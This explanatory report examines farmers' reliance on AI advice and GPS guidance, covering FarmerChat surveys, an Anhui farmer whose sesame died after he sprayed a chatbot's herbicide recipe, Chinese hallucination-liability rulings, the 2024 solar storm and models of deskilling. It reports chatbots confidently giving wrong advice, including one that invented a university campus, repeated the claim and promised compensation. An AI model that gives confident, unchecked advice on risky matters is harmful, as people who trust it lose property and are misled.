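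One Kenyan FarmerChat user was pleased to have stopped asking other people for farming advice. He doesn't seem typical, because 79% of the users had shared the app's advice with others in the past month and 45% still counted friends, family or community members among their trusted sources. Farmers still share advice with each other, but some of it now comes from the app instead of their own experience.

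Defenders of these services argue, with good reason, that many users had no adviser before. In the Kenyan survey, 83% of respondents had never had access to anything similar, and 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative. An app can hardly take away a skill that a farmer never had. Someone who learns to recognise a plant disease from FarmerChat has gained a skill, even if an extension worker would have taught it better.

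Farmers without advisers still have skills, because they have to decide for themselves or copy their neighbours, and an app could displace this judgement. The risk is lowest when the advice is new to the user. In the Kenyan survey, 61% said that all or most of the information was new to them. The other 39% already knew at least some of what the app told them, and could lose practice in those areas. The app could also keep users' children from learning to make these decisions themselves.

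There is better evidence for the benefits of these services than for the harm. The Odisha trial found slightly better knowledge and fewer severe losses, while the argument that farmers will become dependent rests on reasoning and a few anecdotes. It would be wrong to keep useful advice from people who have almost none because of a loss of skill that nobody has measured. The case for caution becomes stronger as the apps take over more of the work. For example, Digital Green plans to add an AI agent that compares local prices and helps the farmer buy fertiliser, so farmers would have less need to compare prices themselves.

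Extension workers may have more skill to lose than farmers, because they have training that an app could replace. Krishna interviewed people in India, Sri Lanka, Kenya and Malawi and found that farmers valued AI most when an extension worker or a local woman entrepreneur acted as an intermediary between them and the software. He also found that extension officers were certifying AI advice they could not verify. A farmer who asks an officer for a second opinion may therefore get the app's answer again, with the officer's endorsement.

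## A sesame farmer in Chuzhou who trusted a chatbot's herbicide recipe

Nobody has tested whether farmers notice a chatbot's mistakes, so the evidence so far comes from accidents. Wu, a 67-year-old farmer from Chuzhou in the eastern Chinese province of Anhui, lost 25 acres of crops. His case is useful because a reporter read his conversation with the chatbot.

### The recipe

Wu began using an AI app a little over a year before the accident, asking it when to spray and when to fertilise, according to 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Chinese outlet Litchi News. At first he only half believed the answers, but they seemed sound, and over time he came to follow them completely. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* adds that he eventually followed them without checking.

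On 10 July 2026 he asked how to weed his rice, then how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame, and then for a plan that suited a spraying drone. 愛傳媒's *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026) gives this order. The app produced a "complete" plan for a hundred mu of sesame, with four chemicals to mix:

| Chemical | What farmers use it for |
|---|---|
| Haloxyfop-P | Killing grasses |
| Fomesafen | Killing broadleaf weeds |
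| Thiamethoxam | Killing sap-sucking insects |
| Emamectin benzoate | Killing caterpillars |

Wu sprayed the mixture on 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres). By the next day the weeds and the sesame were both dying, and Wu said the sesame was dying faster. Some accounts, such as the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, give the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which makes the field six times too big.

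### Why fomesafen kills sesame

Fomesafen blocks an enzyme that plants need to make chlorophyll. A chlorophyll precursor then builds up in the leaf, and in sunlight it produces a reactive form of oxygen that breaks the cells open. Leaves can wither within a day. Soybean survives because it breaks the herbicide down before it does much damage. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* points out, but it lacks soybean's protection.

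A local pesticide dealer told Litchi News that fomesafen is for soybean fields and that farmers must not spray it on sesame. An agricultural technician added that farmers can use it on some other crops, but only if they aim the spray at the weeds. Wu used a drone, which covers everything from above and so could not target the weeds.

The rest of the recipe was reasonable. Haloxyfop spares most broadleaf crops, and the insecticides don't kill plants. Haloxyfop and fomesafen are also a sensible combination for soybean, which tolerates both, so the app may have given Wu a soybean recipe with the wrong crop in its title. A mix-up with his earlier question about rice is less likely, because fomesafen can harm rice too. *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, from the agriculture department of Heilongjiang province in China's far north-east, advises against planting rice, maize, potatoes, vegetables and several other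 crops for a year on land treated with a high dose of fomesafen.

That advice also matters for Wu's recovery, since it could limit what he grows next. It's uncertain how much it applies to him, because Litchi News gave no doses and the herbicide probably breaks down faster in Anhui's warmer soil.

### How much of the story is certain

Much of the coverage repeats Litchi News, so the number of articles is not a good measure of how well the story has been checked. The recipe and its date are the best-supported facts, because the reporter saw them in the chat log. Wu is the only source for the chatbot's year of good answers and for how closely he followed the recipe.

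The evidence that fomesafen caused the damage comes from the dealer, the technicians and the speed of the damage, which fits the way the chemical works. Litchi News mentioned no laboratory test. The app also named fomesafen when Wu asked what had gone wrong, but that is weak evidence because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation for almost any failure. The loss of at least 150,000 yuan (a little over $20,000) is an estimate.

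The chatbot's identity is also uncertain. *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a post by the Guizhou television channel 百姓关注, named it as Doubao, a very popular chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Litchi News did not name it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* states that nobody has publicly confirmed the product or the model. A customer-service worker for the app told Litchi News that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. The worker said the company would look for the page behind the error and had noted Wu's loss.

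The case shows misplaced trust, but it doesn't establish that Wu had lost a skill. To avoid the mistake without help, he needed to know that fomesafen kills broadleaf plants and that sesame is one. It's unclear whether he knew this before he had the app. If he did, his mistake might be a case of deskilling. If he had always asked a dealer which herbicide to buy, he had no such skill to lose and just asked the chatbot instead. The clearest change in his own account is that he stopped doubting the answers, which is automation bias and can happen to an expert. The case also can't show how common such crop losses are, because Wu made the news when his crop died, while farmers who followed a chatbot's recipe and had a good season did not.

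### What a year of good answers is worth

Wu's trust was not foolish. He tried the chatbot, found it useful and relied on it more, which is how people usually come to trust a doctor or a mechanic. But an adviser that has made no known mistakes may still be less reliable than it seems.

Suppose every answer has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of getting $n$ good answers in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

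$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shortcut $3/n$ works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Its result is a little too high when $n$ is small, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Good answers in a row | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 100 good answers, the app could still be wrong up to 3% of the time, though the true rate may well be lower. At 3%, a farmer who asks 20 more questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with every error rate equally likely, the chance that the next answer is wrong is 1 in 102.

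This holds only for questions of the same kind. A hundred good answers about when to fertilise are little evidence that a chatbot will be right about which herbicides to mix for sesame. If Wu had never asked it about that before, he had no relevant past answers to judge it by.

People don't naturally judge a chatbot's reliability separately for each kind of question. 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) describes a man named Shi from Zhejiang province who used Doubao almost every day for contracts and documents. Because he trusted it with those, he also followed its advice on which day to bury his mother. The app later contradicted its answer, and he sued.

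A track record also includes only the failures that somebody notices. If the app had told Wu to fertilise a week too late, he might have lost a little of his yield and blamed the rain. He told Litchi News that the earlier answers were fairly thorough, which is partly a judgement of how they read. If the company changed the model during the year, some of his good answers came from a different model than the one that gave him the herbicide recipe.

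### Checking the recipe before spraying

A chatbot that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may guess instead of declining, and a farmer who doesn't know the subject can't tell a confident guess from a fact. In Wu's case, though, the model may have had the knowledge, since the app linked fomesafen to the dead sesame once he asked. If he had asked before spraying whether each chemical was safe on sesame, the answer might have exposed the mistake. That check would have been free but weak, because both answers would come from the same source.

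Spraying one mu and waiting would have been a better check. Wu lost 150,000 yuan on 150 mu, or 1,000 yuan per mu, so the test would have cost about 1,000 yuan of sesame and saved the other 149,000.

He didn't know the recipe was bad, of course, so the fair comparison includes the times when a test turns out to be unnecessary. Let $p$ be the chance that the recipe kills the crop, and $c$ the cost of the extra drone flight and the delay. Spraying everything at once loses $150{,}000\,p$ yuan on average. Testing first loses $1{,}000\,p + c$, provided that the strip reveals the problem. Testing is therefore cheaper whenever

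$$c < 149{,}000\,p$$

If $p$ is 3%, the test is worth up to 4,470 yuan. That falls to 1,490 yuan at 1% and 149 yuan at 0.1%. An extra flight over one mu and a day or two of waiting would probably cost less than 1,490 yuan, unless rain was coming or the insects were spreading fast. Wu could also have used a smaller patch, since ten square metres of his sesame were worth only about 15 yuan.

The strip would have worked because the damage was so large and so quick. The cotton farmers in Warangal had too few plots to detect a modest difference in yield between seeds, but anyone could see one dead strip beside 149 healthy mu. A strip sprayed the day before can't reveal a small loss of yield, an insecticide that doesn't work, or a residue that harms the next crop.

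It also requires no knowledge of herbicides, so it protects a farmer who has lost that knowledge or never had it. Wu had other checks available that were nearly as simple. 百姓关注 passed on advice to read the label, use the product only on the crops listed there, and have a technician confirm anything involving pesticides. Anhui also has a public farming hotline, 12316, for these questions.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

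Wu told Litchi News that one sentence of caution with the recipe would have stopped him. Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI output may contain errors and that users should check it, but he had never noticed it. Who bears the loss could depend on whether such a warning is enough.

The main guide is a December 2025 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court that drew wide attention the next month. A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

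浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI is not a legal person and the company had never agreed to stand behind the chatbot's output. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant that someone harmed by it had to show fault. Under Chinese law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without being at fault. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* notes that users must also prove that the error actually harmed them.

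The court said a provider must keep out illegal content, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and take the usual technical steps to make them more accurate, but does not have to guarantee that every answer is right. Liang's provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval to improve accuracy, so the court found no fault. Liang had also failed to show that the error caused him any loss or changed his decisions.

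On this reasoning, Wu would have a stronger case than Liang, though success would be far from certain. Liang complained of a missed opportunity and wasted effort, while Wu lost a standing crop, which is property. He can also point to a direct link between the answer and the damage. Most importantly, the court required more than a general notice when the stakes are high. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, providers must give conspicuous warnings at a suitable time and place when a professional question touches on personal or property safety. That seems to cover a recipe for spraying a hundred mu with herbicide, and small print at the top of the screen may not be enough.

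The company could argue that it warned Wu and that he should have read the pesticide label. Zhang Xin, a lawyer quoted by 愛傳媒, thinks responsibility could depend on the platform's warnings, whether the seller explained which crops the herbicide was for, and whether Wu read the label. A court might therefore divide the loss. Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou court, wrote in a comment on the ruling that people should never trust a chatbot blindly or let it decide for them. That view would not help the case of a farmer who did both. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers consider it an open question what providers owe users who suffer real harm, especially elderly users.

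Shi's lawsuit, which a county court in Zhejiang had heard by September 2026, may give part of the answer. Doubao's user agreement makes users responsible for whatever they do with its answers. Shi's side argues that such terms are unfair and that general warnings are not enough, while the operator denies any fault. Shi blames the burial date for bad luck and strain in his family, which is much harder to prove than damage to a sesame crop.

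## The 2024 solar storm that stopped GPS-guided planting in the American Midwest

A solar storm disrupted satellite positioning across the American Midwest on 10 and 11 May 2024, at the height of corn planting. It was a rare natural experiment because farmers throughout the region lost the same tool within hours, whether or not they were ready to work without it.

The comparison with AI advice is limited because tractor guidance steers along a line and gives no advice, whereas Wu's chatbot told him what to spray and left the decision to him. The storm can therefore show how people recover when a tool fails, but it provides little evidence of whether relying on one weakens their judgement.

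### How the storm moved the tractors

GPS signals reach the ground through the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) describes how material thrown out by the Sun sent energetic particles into this layer, where they knocked electrons off atoms. Electron density rose more than sixfold over parts of the corn belt. The electrons were also unevenly spread, which made the signals fluctuate, so receivers miscalculated their positions or lost the satellites.

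The first reports of GPS problems came from North Dakota at about three in the afternoon. Farms typically had a bad signal for about four hours and some trouble over the next two days. Farmers told researchers that their tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position completely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*.

Ordinary GPS isn't accurate enough for planting, so many farmers use a correction system called real-time kinematic positioning (RTK). A base station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the tractor. This works as long as the signals are distorted in much the same way at both places, but GPS World notes that the storm's disturbances were localised. One chain of John Deere dealerships said its customers' RTK systems were less accurate because they were receiving more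 "bad" corrections, Agriculture Dive reported.

### Planters too wide for the old method

Farmers use GPS on about 70% of planted US acreage, according to *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (Griffin, 2024). The share of farms that use it is much smaller, about a third in Illinois, because large farms are more likely to have the technology. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, also led the 2025 study.

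Before GPS, drivers kept their rows straight with row markers, arms on the planter that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. To mark where the middle of the tractor should go, the arm has to reach past the end of the planter by half the planter's width. That is 15 feet for a 12-row planter, but 60 feet for a 48-row planter.

GPS guidance made marker arms unnecessary, so farmers could buy much wider planters. Some also took the markers off the planters they had. A hunter in Igloolik who learned to navigate by the snowdrifts can still do so when his GPS fails, but a corn farmer without markers can't go back to the old method because it depended on them.

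During the storm, farmers lost some functions that no driver could perform by hand. Modern planters, for example, shut off individual rows when they cross ground that already has seed in it. Griffin and colleagues therefore argue that switching off GPS no longer takes a farm back to the way it worked before GPS.

### What a lost afternoon costs

Corn planted late yields less. Griffin gives the example of an acre that would produce 200 bushels if planted at the best time. Planted on 10 May, it can still produce about 95% of that, but by 31 May the figure is down to 85%. At $4.50 a bushel, the delay costs

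$$200 \times (0.95 - 0.85) \times \$4.50 = \$90 \text{ per acre}$$

A four-hour outage can cause a three-week delay because a farmer who plants Friday's field on Saturday has to push back Saturday's field, and so on until the end of the season. Griffin's 12-row planter covers 20 acres an hour, so four lost hours would delay 80 acres and cost $7,200. A farm with a free day before yields start to fall would lose almost nothing.

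The 2025 study put the loss for a representative Illinois farm that relied on GPS at $12,000 to $17,000. It assumed a lower corn price ($4) and slightly fewer acres per hour, but a much larger yield penalty of 24%, partly because late planting leaves less time for the harvest. It also assumed that the farm planted the delayed acres three weeks late. With a one-week delay, the loss falls to between $2,100 and $2,800.

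Across 12 Midwestern states, the estimates run from 17.4 million to 424 million bushels. Three assumptions account for the whole of this range:

| Assumption | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GPS-using farms affected | 25% | 75% | × 3 |
| Size of planter | 12 rows | 16 rows | × 1.3 |
| Delay in planting | 1 week | 3 weeks | × 6 |
| Corn lost | 17.4 million bushels ($70 million) | 424 million bushels ($1.7 billion) | × 24 |

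None of the three comes from a survey of what farmers did that weekend. Griffin and colleagues chose 25% and 75% because nobody knew how many farms used the more vulnerable correction systems. They also assumed every affected farm stopped for four hours, though they acknowledge that many kept planting. The three-week delay looks pessimistic for many farms, because planting had caught up with its long-term average by 26 May.

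News reports tend to use the higher figures. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* put the average loss per affected farm in the High Plains at $17,000, but in the study that is roughly the worst-case loss for Illinois, the state with the largest losses per farm. The storm clearly cost some farmers money, but the estimate of the total regional loss is little more than a guess.

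### Working out what was wrong

Nick Nemec, a farmer in South Dakota, was planting corn that Friday after weeks of rain had kept him out of his fields. His tractor left gaps and overlaps of up to six rows, then turned sharply left as if to drive in a circle. He told Agri-Pulse that he first suspected a glitch he could fix by pressing the right buttons on the monitor. He bought an upgrade from his dealer before he learned that a solar storm had caused the problem.

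Many farmers thought something mechanical had gone wrong until they started talking to friends, according to MPR News. If a neighbour had the same trouble, the tractor was probably fine, and a farmer could find out with a phone call. Sarah Lovas, an agronomist in North Dakota, said her phone wouldn't stop ringing after four o'clock.

Expert help was less reliable. The Deere dealership chain texted customers on Friday telling them to turn off RTK and use a different correction signal, then revised this advice the next morning, according to Precision Farming Dealer. The government's space weather forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm, but MPR News reports that the forecasters didn't know how it would affect farmers.

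Smaller errors were easier to overlook than a tractor driving in circles. *How May's Geomagnetic Storms Impacted 2024 Planting Season* (Newman, 2024) collected replies from an email group of farmers. One was surprised that his neighbour had not noticed the edge of his field was off by four rows, or 10 feet. A Kentucky farmer who was spraying could check the screen against a driveway that ran through the field. He saw that he was more than 30 feet off and went back to spray an extra pass.

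Drivers who didn't notice the error may have found it months later. Agriculture Dive reported the dealership's warning that stored guidance lines would no longer match the rows when farmers returned to spray or harvest.

### Why some farmers stopped and others kept planting

Farmers who still had row markers carried on most easily. Agri-Pulse reported that Ryan Hiser in Ohio and Tom VanderWal in South Dakota switched to theirs. VanderWal could not vary the seeding rate across the field as his agronomist had recommended. John Holles, a Minnesota farmer in Newman's email group, used his markers without the automatic row shut-offs and pointed out that he hadn't had shut-offs 20 years earlier either.

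Nemec had removed his markers and lost about seven hours. Another Minnesota farmer, Michelle O'Connor, told MPR News that her John Deere had no switch for planting manually. The missing equipment is enough to explain why both farmers stopped planting, however well they could steer.

Newer receivers also helped. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* says its latest model held up because it tracks about 40 satellites and discards disturbed signals. The company sells these receivers, so its account is not neutral, but Griffin and colleagues also thought receivers using several satellite systems may have been less vulnerable.

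Other farmers could have kept going but had good reasons to wait. Specialists at two state universities told Agri-Pulse that farmers should park or wait until the signal returned. Miller (2024), in *Manage Effects of Solar Storms*, quotes Griffin's advice not to panic and to "get an early lunch". Planting by eye leaves crooked rows with uneven gaps, which make later work in the same field harder. Griffin and colleagues say untidy rows can also count against a farmer who is competing to lease land.

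Whether waiting makes sense depends on how late the season is. On the 2025 study's figures, waiting costs about $32 an acre if the delay is one week and $195 if it is three. A farmer with markers had much less reason to wait. Griffin told Castillo (2024), in *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million*, that drivers using visual markers overlap their passes by about 10%. At that rate, a farm with a 12-row planter would still finish about nine-tenths of its afternoon's planting. Its loss from a three-week delay would fall from about $12,400 to $1,200, plus the cost of some wasted seed.

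Very little of the evidence points to lost skill. Hiser, VanderWal and Holles went back to the old method the same day, so they could evidently still use it. But farmers who keep their markers may also have kept in practice, so these three cases don't show that everyone could have done the same.

Age probably matters too. Farmers used automatic guidance on about 5% of corn acreage in 2001 and on half of planted acreage by around 2013. Older farmers spent years steering by hand, while someone who started on a large farm in 2015 may never have learned to plant a straight row without GPS. That would be never-skilling, but nobody has compared the two groups.

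RNT Foundation's *Will the May 10 GPS outage affect farm profitability?* (2024) lists expertise, equipment and labour among the things farms sometimes lack when they need to go back to older methods. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS and offers no data on whether farmers lack the expertise. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by giving farmers a tractor with markers and no GPS, then measuring their rows.

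Current evidence suggests that most of the stoppage happened because equipment had been lost and farmers sensibly chose to wait. It is still a warning about fallback, because even a driver with perfect steering skills can't use them on a planter designed to depend on satellite guidance.

### Warnings and the next storm

Farmers had come to trust GPS guidance during an unusually calm period. Its use spread rapidly during the solar cycle that ended in 2019, which included none of the most extreme days of magnetic disturbance since 2000. Like Wu's year of good answers, farmers' experience of reliable guidance came mostly from easier conditions than the 2024 storm.

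Storms at the top of the official scale occur on about four days in each 11-year solar cycle. Griffin and colleagues also counted less extreme disturbances, and found 356 days with strong ones over eight cycles. Of these days, 27, or about three per cycle, fell in the busiest weeks for planting corn. Many of the disturbances were weaker than the May 2024 storm, so not all would stop a planter.

Another large storm came 18 months later, in November 2025. In a 2026 analysis, Endawoke Yizengaw and colleagues found disturbances almost from coast to coast and position errors of more than 10 metres in some places, according to Starr (2026) in *GPS Glitched Across The US by as Much as 33 Feet*. This storm came at a better time for farmers. It interrupted tillage and fertiliser work, but most of the harvest was probably over, according to AgWeb's *Why the Northern Lights Are More Like Caution Lights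 to Farmers*.

Griffin had already argued in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025) that the calm years were the real anomaly. In September 2026, he analyzed whether the 2024 storm was a once-in-a-lifetime event for farming, in work listed on AgManager.info's *Terry Griffin* page.

Warnings now reach farmers more directly. In April 2025, during planting, AgWeb's *Will Geomagnetic Storm Watch Slow Down Farmers in the Field?* (2025) passed on a government alert about a coming storm. Griffin tells farmers with GPS trouble to check the government's online chart of magnetic activity. If the bars are green, the fault is probably in their own equipment and they should call the dealer, but if the bars have been dark red for about nine hours, a solar storm is probably the cause.

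The chart would have saved Nemec the price of an upgrade, but it would not have helped him plant his corn. Griffin and colleagues doubt that advance warnings can prevent most losses, because many farms already plant as fast as they can at that time of year. A forecast is more useful when farmers have a choice. Peanut growers, for example, can wait for the signal to return, or steer by hand while digging and lose about 11% of the crop.

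The equipment has changed less than the warnings have, and experts told MPR News in June 2026 that there had been no widespread upgrades to prevent a repeat. In 2024, Griffin suggested that farmers get their old row markers out of the shed, but this helps only those who kept them and whose planters are still narrow enough to use them.

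## Whether a community can notice and recover from an error its members share

The solar storm disrupted farms across the Midwest in one afternoon, but farmers could easily see when a tractor was driving in circles, and they soon learned from friends that their own machines weren't at fault. Bad advice can reach just as many people without looking wrong, and a community can recover from it only if somebody notices in time and the others listen.

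### The same average loss, all in one season

Suppose 100 farmers each decide for themselves when to sow, and each has a 5% chance per season of choosing so badly that the crop fails, independently of the others. On average, five crops fail each season. If all 100 instead follow one advisor that is wrong in 5% of seasons, the average is still five, but all the crops fail in about one season in 20 and none fail in the rest.

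| | Each farmer decides alone | All follow one advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per season | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance that nobody fails | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |

The difference matters because farmers can help each other. If five crops fail, the other 95 farmers can make up the loss by each giving about 5% of their harvest, but if all 100 fail, nobody nearby has grain or seed to spare. The community may also have little warning, since it has a 36% chance of going 20 seasons without a failure.

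The comparison flatters farmers who decide alone, because real farmers don't err independently. They share the weather and copy one another, as the seed fads in Warangal showed. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two farmers' errors, the variance of the number of failures among $n$ farmers is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors of 100 farmers raises the standard deviation to 7.2, more than three times the figure for independent errors. A village where farmers were copying a few prominent neighbours before the advisor arrived had less variety to lose.

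An advisor may also be more accurate than the farmers. If it is wrong in only 1% of seasons, each farmer's risk falls from 5% to 1%, though all 100 still fail together once in a century on average. Any one farmer would be sensible to follow it, but a government that has to feed the district when they all fail has more reason to worry.

### Who would notice

Suppose $k$ farmers still check the advice against what they know, and each has a chance $q$ of spotting a given error. If their checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

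$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| Farmers who still check | Each spots 10% of errors | Each spots 2% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 64% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |

This result is encouraging for a community of mediocre checkers, because fifty people who each miss nine errors out of ten almost never all miss the same one. But the protection weakens if people stop checking or get worse at it, and nearly disappears if both happen.

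This depends heavily on the assumption that farmers spot errors independently. Suppose half of the advisor's errors involve something no local farmer could know, such as how a new chemical behaves, and each farmer has a 20% chance of spotting each of the rest. The average farmer still spots 10% of errors, but 50 farmers together now catch only half of them. Adding more local farmers won't help, because they all lack the same knowledge. Checks also stop being independent when everyone asks the same extension officer, particularly if the officer gets the answer from the app whose advice the farmers are checking.

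A warning also has to be believed before it can help. People who check advice sometimes reject good advice, so suppose each of the 50 farmers wrongly objects to 2% of it. In a season when the advisor is right, there is a 64% chance that at least one farmer will raise a false alarm. If the advisor is wrong in 5% of seasons, only about one in 13 seasons with a warning has a real error, so it is quite reasonable for neighbours to ignore a lone objector.

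They could wait until three farmers object before acting. With 50 checkers, this rule still catches 89% of errors, and false alarms fall to 8% of good seasons. With five checkers, it catches less than 1% of errors. A community with few checkers must therefore either act on every complaint or hardly ever act, so it is worse off than a reader might conclude from the 41% in the table.

Finally, the error has to show before everyone has acted on it. Wu's sesame was visibly dying a day after he sprayed it. If his neighbours had planned to spray the same mixture later that week, they would have seen the damage in time to stop. A wrong sowing date is much harder to catch in time, because the whole district sows within a short period and the damage appears afterwards. Farmers who act at different times can learn from each other's mistakes even if they all follow the same advice.

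### What neighbours learn from each other

Two studies suggest that farmers learn from each other's results. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) followed Indian households through the early years of the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were new. Farmers earned more from the seeds as they and their neighbours gained experience. But they didn't fully take into account what their own planting would teach the village, so they experimented less than would have been best for everyone.

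Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, studied farmers in Ghana who were starting to grow pineapples. They asked each farmer whom he or she talked to about farming, rather than assuming that people learn from whoever lives closest. Farmers moved their fertiliser use towards that of contacts who had done surprisingly well. The pattern did not appear for a crop that farmers already knew how to grow, which makes it less likely that the pineapple farmers were simply responding to the same soil or weather.

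Both studies are observational, but together they make a good case that neighbours can correct one another. They also show that this depends on neighbours doing different things. The Ghanaian farmers could learn about fertiliser because their contacts had used different amounts and got different results. If an advisor had recommended one amount and everyone had used it, they would have had nothing to compare. And if farmers already experiment too little because others get much of the benefit, a cheap advisor will probably make them experiment less.

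Rogers' paradox is a related problem from the theory of cultural evolution. As *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) explains it, people can learn for themselves or copy others, which is easier. Copying is the better choice as long as enough others are still learning for themselves, so more people copy until it no longer has an advantage. The population then does no better on average than if copying were impossible.

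*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained unless people could relearn for themselves after copying failed. A programmer can do this in an afternoon, but a farmer who has sown at the wrong time may have to wait a year to try again.

### Models in which reliance erodes skill

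The calculation of whether a community notices a shared error holds the number of checkers and their skill constant, but several recent models describe how skill might change as people rely on AI.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put skill on a scale from 0 to 1. People improve when they do a task themselves and decline when they hand it over. If someone always hands over a fraction $p$ of tasks, and $\Delta$ is the strength of the decline relative to learning, skill settles at

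$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, a person who hands over a fifth of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and one who hands over half ends up with 0.33.

The result is more dramatic if people rely on the AI more whenever it does better than they do. In one example, two people both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. The one who starts by handing over 30% of tasks improves, overtakes the AI and eventually stops using it. The one who starts at 40% gets worse, relies on it more and eventually has no skill left. With a better AI, more people lose their skill in this way. Huang and Vishnoi found the same pattern in several variations of the model, but they intend the model as a qualitative account and did not calibrate it to human behaviour.

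Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar idea to make much more specific predictions. Skill $H$ changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

where $D$ is the share of work handed to AI. The first term is learning from the remaining work, at rate $\alpha$, and the second is forgetting, at rate $\beta$. In a second equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and when others are doing the same. In simulations, human skill collapses once AI ability passes about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is expert level.

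Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to four studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study and the Turkish school experiment. But for each study they adjusted one rate to match one number, so the equation was bound to fit. The numbers are also doubtful measures of forgetting. The Turkish pupils scored 17% below a control group, which doesn't mean they had lost 17% of what they once knew. For GPS, Park and colleagues converted a correlation of −0.68 among 13 people into a 30% loss of skill. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

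Its claim that a decade of reliance could take centuries to reverse is weaker still. The simulations set $\varepsilon$, which represents how well people can relearn from almost nothing, at 0.01. Raising it to 0.25 cuts the recovery time by nearly two-thirds. The equation also leaves out teaching. If a few elders in a community still have a skill, they can teach the others, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

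In the same simulations, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their eventual skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which is less than a third of full skill. Park and colleagues nonetheless describe this as preserving most of people's capability.

The results of other models depend heavily on what their designers assume about learning with AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI help as a perfect substitute for effort, so more help automatically means less effort and lower skill. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), Di Santi and Florida simulate people who learn about 48 times faster alone than with AI. They caution that the simulation doesn't estimate how fast real people lose skill.

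*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who can learn from engaging with AI. They gain little from an AI that never works, because it gives them no useful output to study, and they get little practice doing the work themselves if the AI never fails. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) allow for the possibility that AI improves thinking as well as weakens it, and call irreversible decline an open question.

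These models show how a small difference in early reliance could become a large one, but they aren't evidence that this is happening to farmers, because the modeled decline comes from assumptions that no field study has tested. Most of those assumptions would not hold for the customer-service workers who learned by copying their assistant's replies.

### Models of knowledge collapse

A community can also lose knowledge because its members stop producing it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge, such as how a disease spreads, and knowledge of their own situation. When people work to understand their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. When AI gives them good personal advice, they put in less effort, and the shared knowledge grows more slowly.

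If $X_t$ is the precision of the community's general knowledge in period $t$, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the size of the group that pools what it learns, and $\lambda$ is how much each unit of effort contributes. The last term, $\Sigma^2$, represents change in the world, which makes old knowledge less useful. For example, a village's knowledge of pests becomes less useful when new pests arrive.

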